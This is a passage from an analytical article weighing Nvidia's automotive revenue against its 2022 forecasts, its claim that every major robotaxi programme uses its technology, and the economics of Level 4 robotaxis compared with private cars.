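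Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so the six years run roughly from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2028. The table gives Nvidia's reported revenue, rounded.

| Fiscal year | Automotive revenue | Company revenue | Automotive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.9 billion | $27 billion | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $1.1 billion | $61 billion | 1.8% |
| 2025 | $1.7 billion | $130 billion | 1.3% |
| 2026 | $2.3 billion | $216 billion | 1.1% |
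| 2027, first three quarters | Not shown separately | $294 billion | Unknown |

Car revenue in the first four years totaled about $6 billion, or 55% of the pipeline in two-thirds of the time. Nvidia would need another $5 billion in fiscal 2027 and 2028 to reach the target. If car revenue stays at its fiscal 2026 level, the six-year total will be about $10.7 billion. The revenue forecast was good, and considerably more accurate than the predicted dates for automated driving.

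But the total is a poor measure of how the particular deals Nvidia had in mind in 2022 turned out, because it includes sales under later contracts and money from cockpit computers and development work. A Chinese carmaker that bought more Orin chips than expected could offset Jaguar Land Rover's delay. Almost all of this revenue came from cars that need a driver, so Nvidia could meet its financial forecast in full without Level 4.

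The comparison gets harder from May 2026, when Nvidia began reporting automotive together with PCs, game consoles, workstations, robotics and mobile-network equipment under "Edge Computing". Colette Kress, the finance chief, described the new categories in Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and said the company had published nine past quarters on the same basis. Investors can use those figures to track Edge Computing as a whole, but not the car business within it.

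Nvidia's Edge Computing category, which includes automotive, brought in $8.2 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 42% on a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Automotive revenue was about $0.6 billion in the same quarter of the previous year. If it also grew 42%, it is now over $0.8 billion a quarter, or about 0.7% of Nvidia's $115.8 billion total. This is an estimate, and automotive revenue could have grown much faster or shrunk.

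Data centres account for about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). They brought in $107.6 billion in one quarter, nearly 18 times as much as the car business did in four years. Nvidia can easily afford to support Hyperion through years of delay. It may profit more from selling a carmaker training computers, which count as data-centre sales, than from selling the chips in its cars.

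For the same reason, losing the car business would hardly affect Nvidia. Huang, who had promoted self-driving cars for a decade, resigned on 12 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026). Kress is now interim chief executive. Carmakers that plan to use Nvidia's platform into the 2030s have to hope that the next permanent chief executive is as interested in it as Huang was.

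### "Every major robotaxi program"

Nvidia made a much broader claim in its September survey, saying that every major robotaxi programme at commercial scale used its technology for at least one of training, simulation and in-car computing.

Because of the "or", this claim includes companies that train their driving models on Nvidia chips, even if their cars contain none. Nvidia's chips are the usual choice for training large neural networks, so the claim could be true and still be very little evidence of Hyperion's adoption. Nvidia also did not define "major" or "commercial scale".

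| Service | Nvidia technology named in the survey | Nvidia chip in the car | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Not listed | Not stated | About 14 million rides in 2025 |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | Not listed | Not stated | Over 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025 |
| Pony.ai | Newest driving computer | Yes | More than 1,800 robotaxis in late 2026 |
| Tesla | Training | No, Tesla designs its own | Began in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 20 cars |
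| Zoox | In-car computing, training and simulation | Yes | Public rides in Las Vegas since September 2025 |

The figures for Waymo and Baidu are about a year old, and both services have probably grown since. Rides and vehicles are also different measures, so the table gives only a rough idea of relative size.

Nvidia names about 30 companies in the survey but not Waymo or Baidu, the two largest services in the table. Both could still be customers that prefer not to be named. Baidu and Waymo's sister company, Google, design their own AI chips but could also buy Nvidia's. If either used no Nvidia technology, the word "every" would be wrong, because any sensible definition of a major programme includes Waymo.

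Tesla shows most clearly how broad the claim is. It buys training computers from Nvidia, which is valuable business for Nvidia, but it has adopted nothing resembling Hyperion.

Pony.ai and Zoox are better evidence for the platform, since their driverless services depend on Nvidia computers in the cars. The same is true of WeRide, at least for its GXRs with Thor. But all three companies developed their own driving software over many years, so they don't show what a carmaker can achieve with Nvidia's software.

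Nvidia also cites a forecast that the robotaxi market will reach $400 billion by 2035, with more than 6 million vehicles. The world had roughly 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, so the fleet would have to nearly double every year for ten years. Small fleets can grow that fast, but few industries have sustained that rate once they had to build, clean and insure hundreds of thousands of cars.

### Whether this time is different

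Nvidia argues that results will be better this time because chips are faster, models can reason and robotaxis already work. In Berlin in October, Huang called robotaxis "the first mass-market application of robotics and physical AI".

Nvidia's chips have become faster. Thor is probably about four times as fast as Orin at the same numerical precision, and Hyperion 10 has two Thors. More computing power lets a car run larger models. That would have helped with Audi's Level 4 target for 2020, which was far beyond the driving software of the time. But it does not address the causes of the other disappointments, such as a lack of regulations, expensive lidars and delayed cars.

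Reasoning models are a more interesting change because they are meant for the rare situations that earlier systems handled badly. Alpamayo 1.5, which Nvidia released in March 2026, also lets developers set limits on its behaviour in plain text, according to GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars*. So far the evidence comes mostly from simulation, where the models still have frequent incidents. Nobody has yet shown that a reasoning model makes a Level 4 service safer or cheaper to launch.

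The driverless services already running are the best reason to expect more from the 2026 deals than from the earlier ones. In 2017 a carmaker that promised Level 4 was betting that it was possible at all, and Waymo and its Chinese competitors have since shown that it is. Germany, Japan and China now have ways to approve automated cars, so a company with a finished system is less likely to be stuck without approval, as Audi was. It is still unclear whether companies that started later can reach Level 4 with parts bought from suppliers, and at a price that makes sense.

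The biggest difference between robotaxis and the cars in Nvidia's earlier deals is the cost of the self-driving equipment per hour of driving. Suppose the extra sensors, computers and backup systems cost $10,000. In a private car driven for an hour a day over ten years, they add $2.74 to each hour of driving. In a taxi that works ten hours a day for five years, they add 55 cents, and the taxi also saves a driver's wages. A fleet operator might therefore be able to make Level 4 profitable in a much plainer car, even though Mercedes-Benz could not make Level 3 profitable in a luxury saloon.

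Nvidia's record with private cars is therefore less useful for predicting how its robotaxi partners will fare than for predicting how BYD's or Hyundai's consumer cars will. The robotaxi partners are better compared with Pony.ai and WeRide, which needed years of testing in particular cities before they could operate without a driver. A shared computer design may shorten that testing, but most of the companies on the March list have barely started it.
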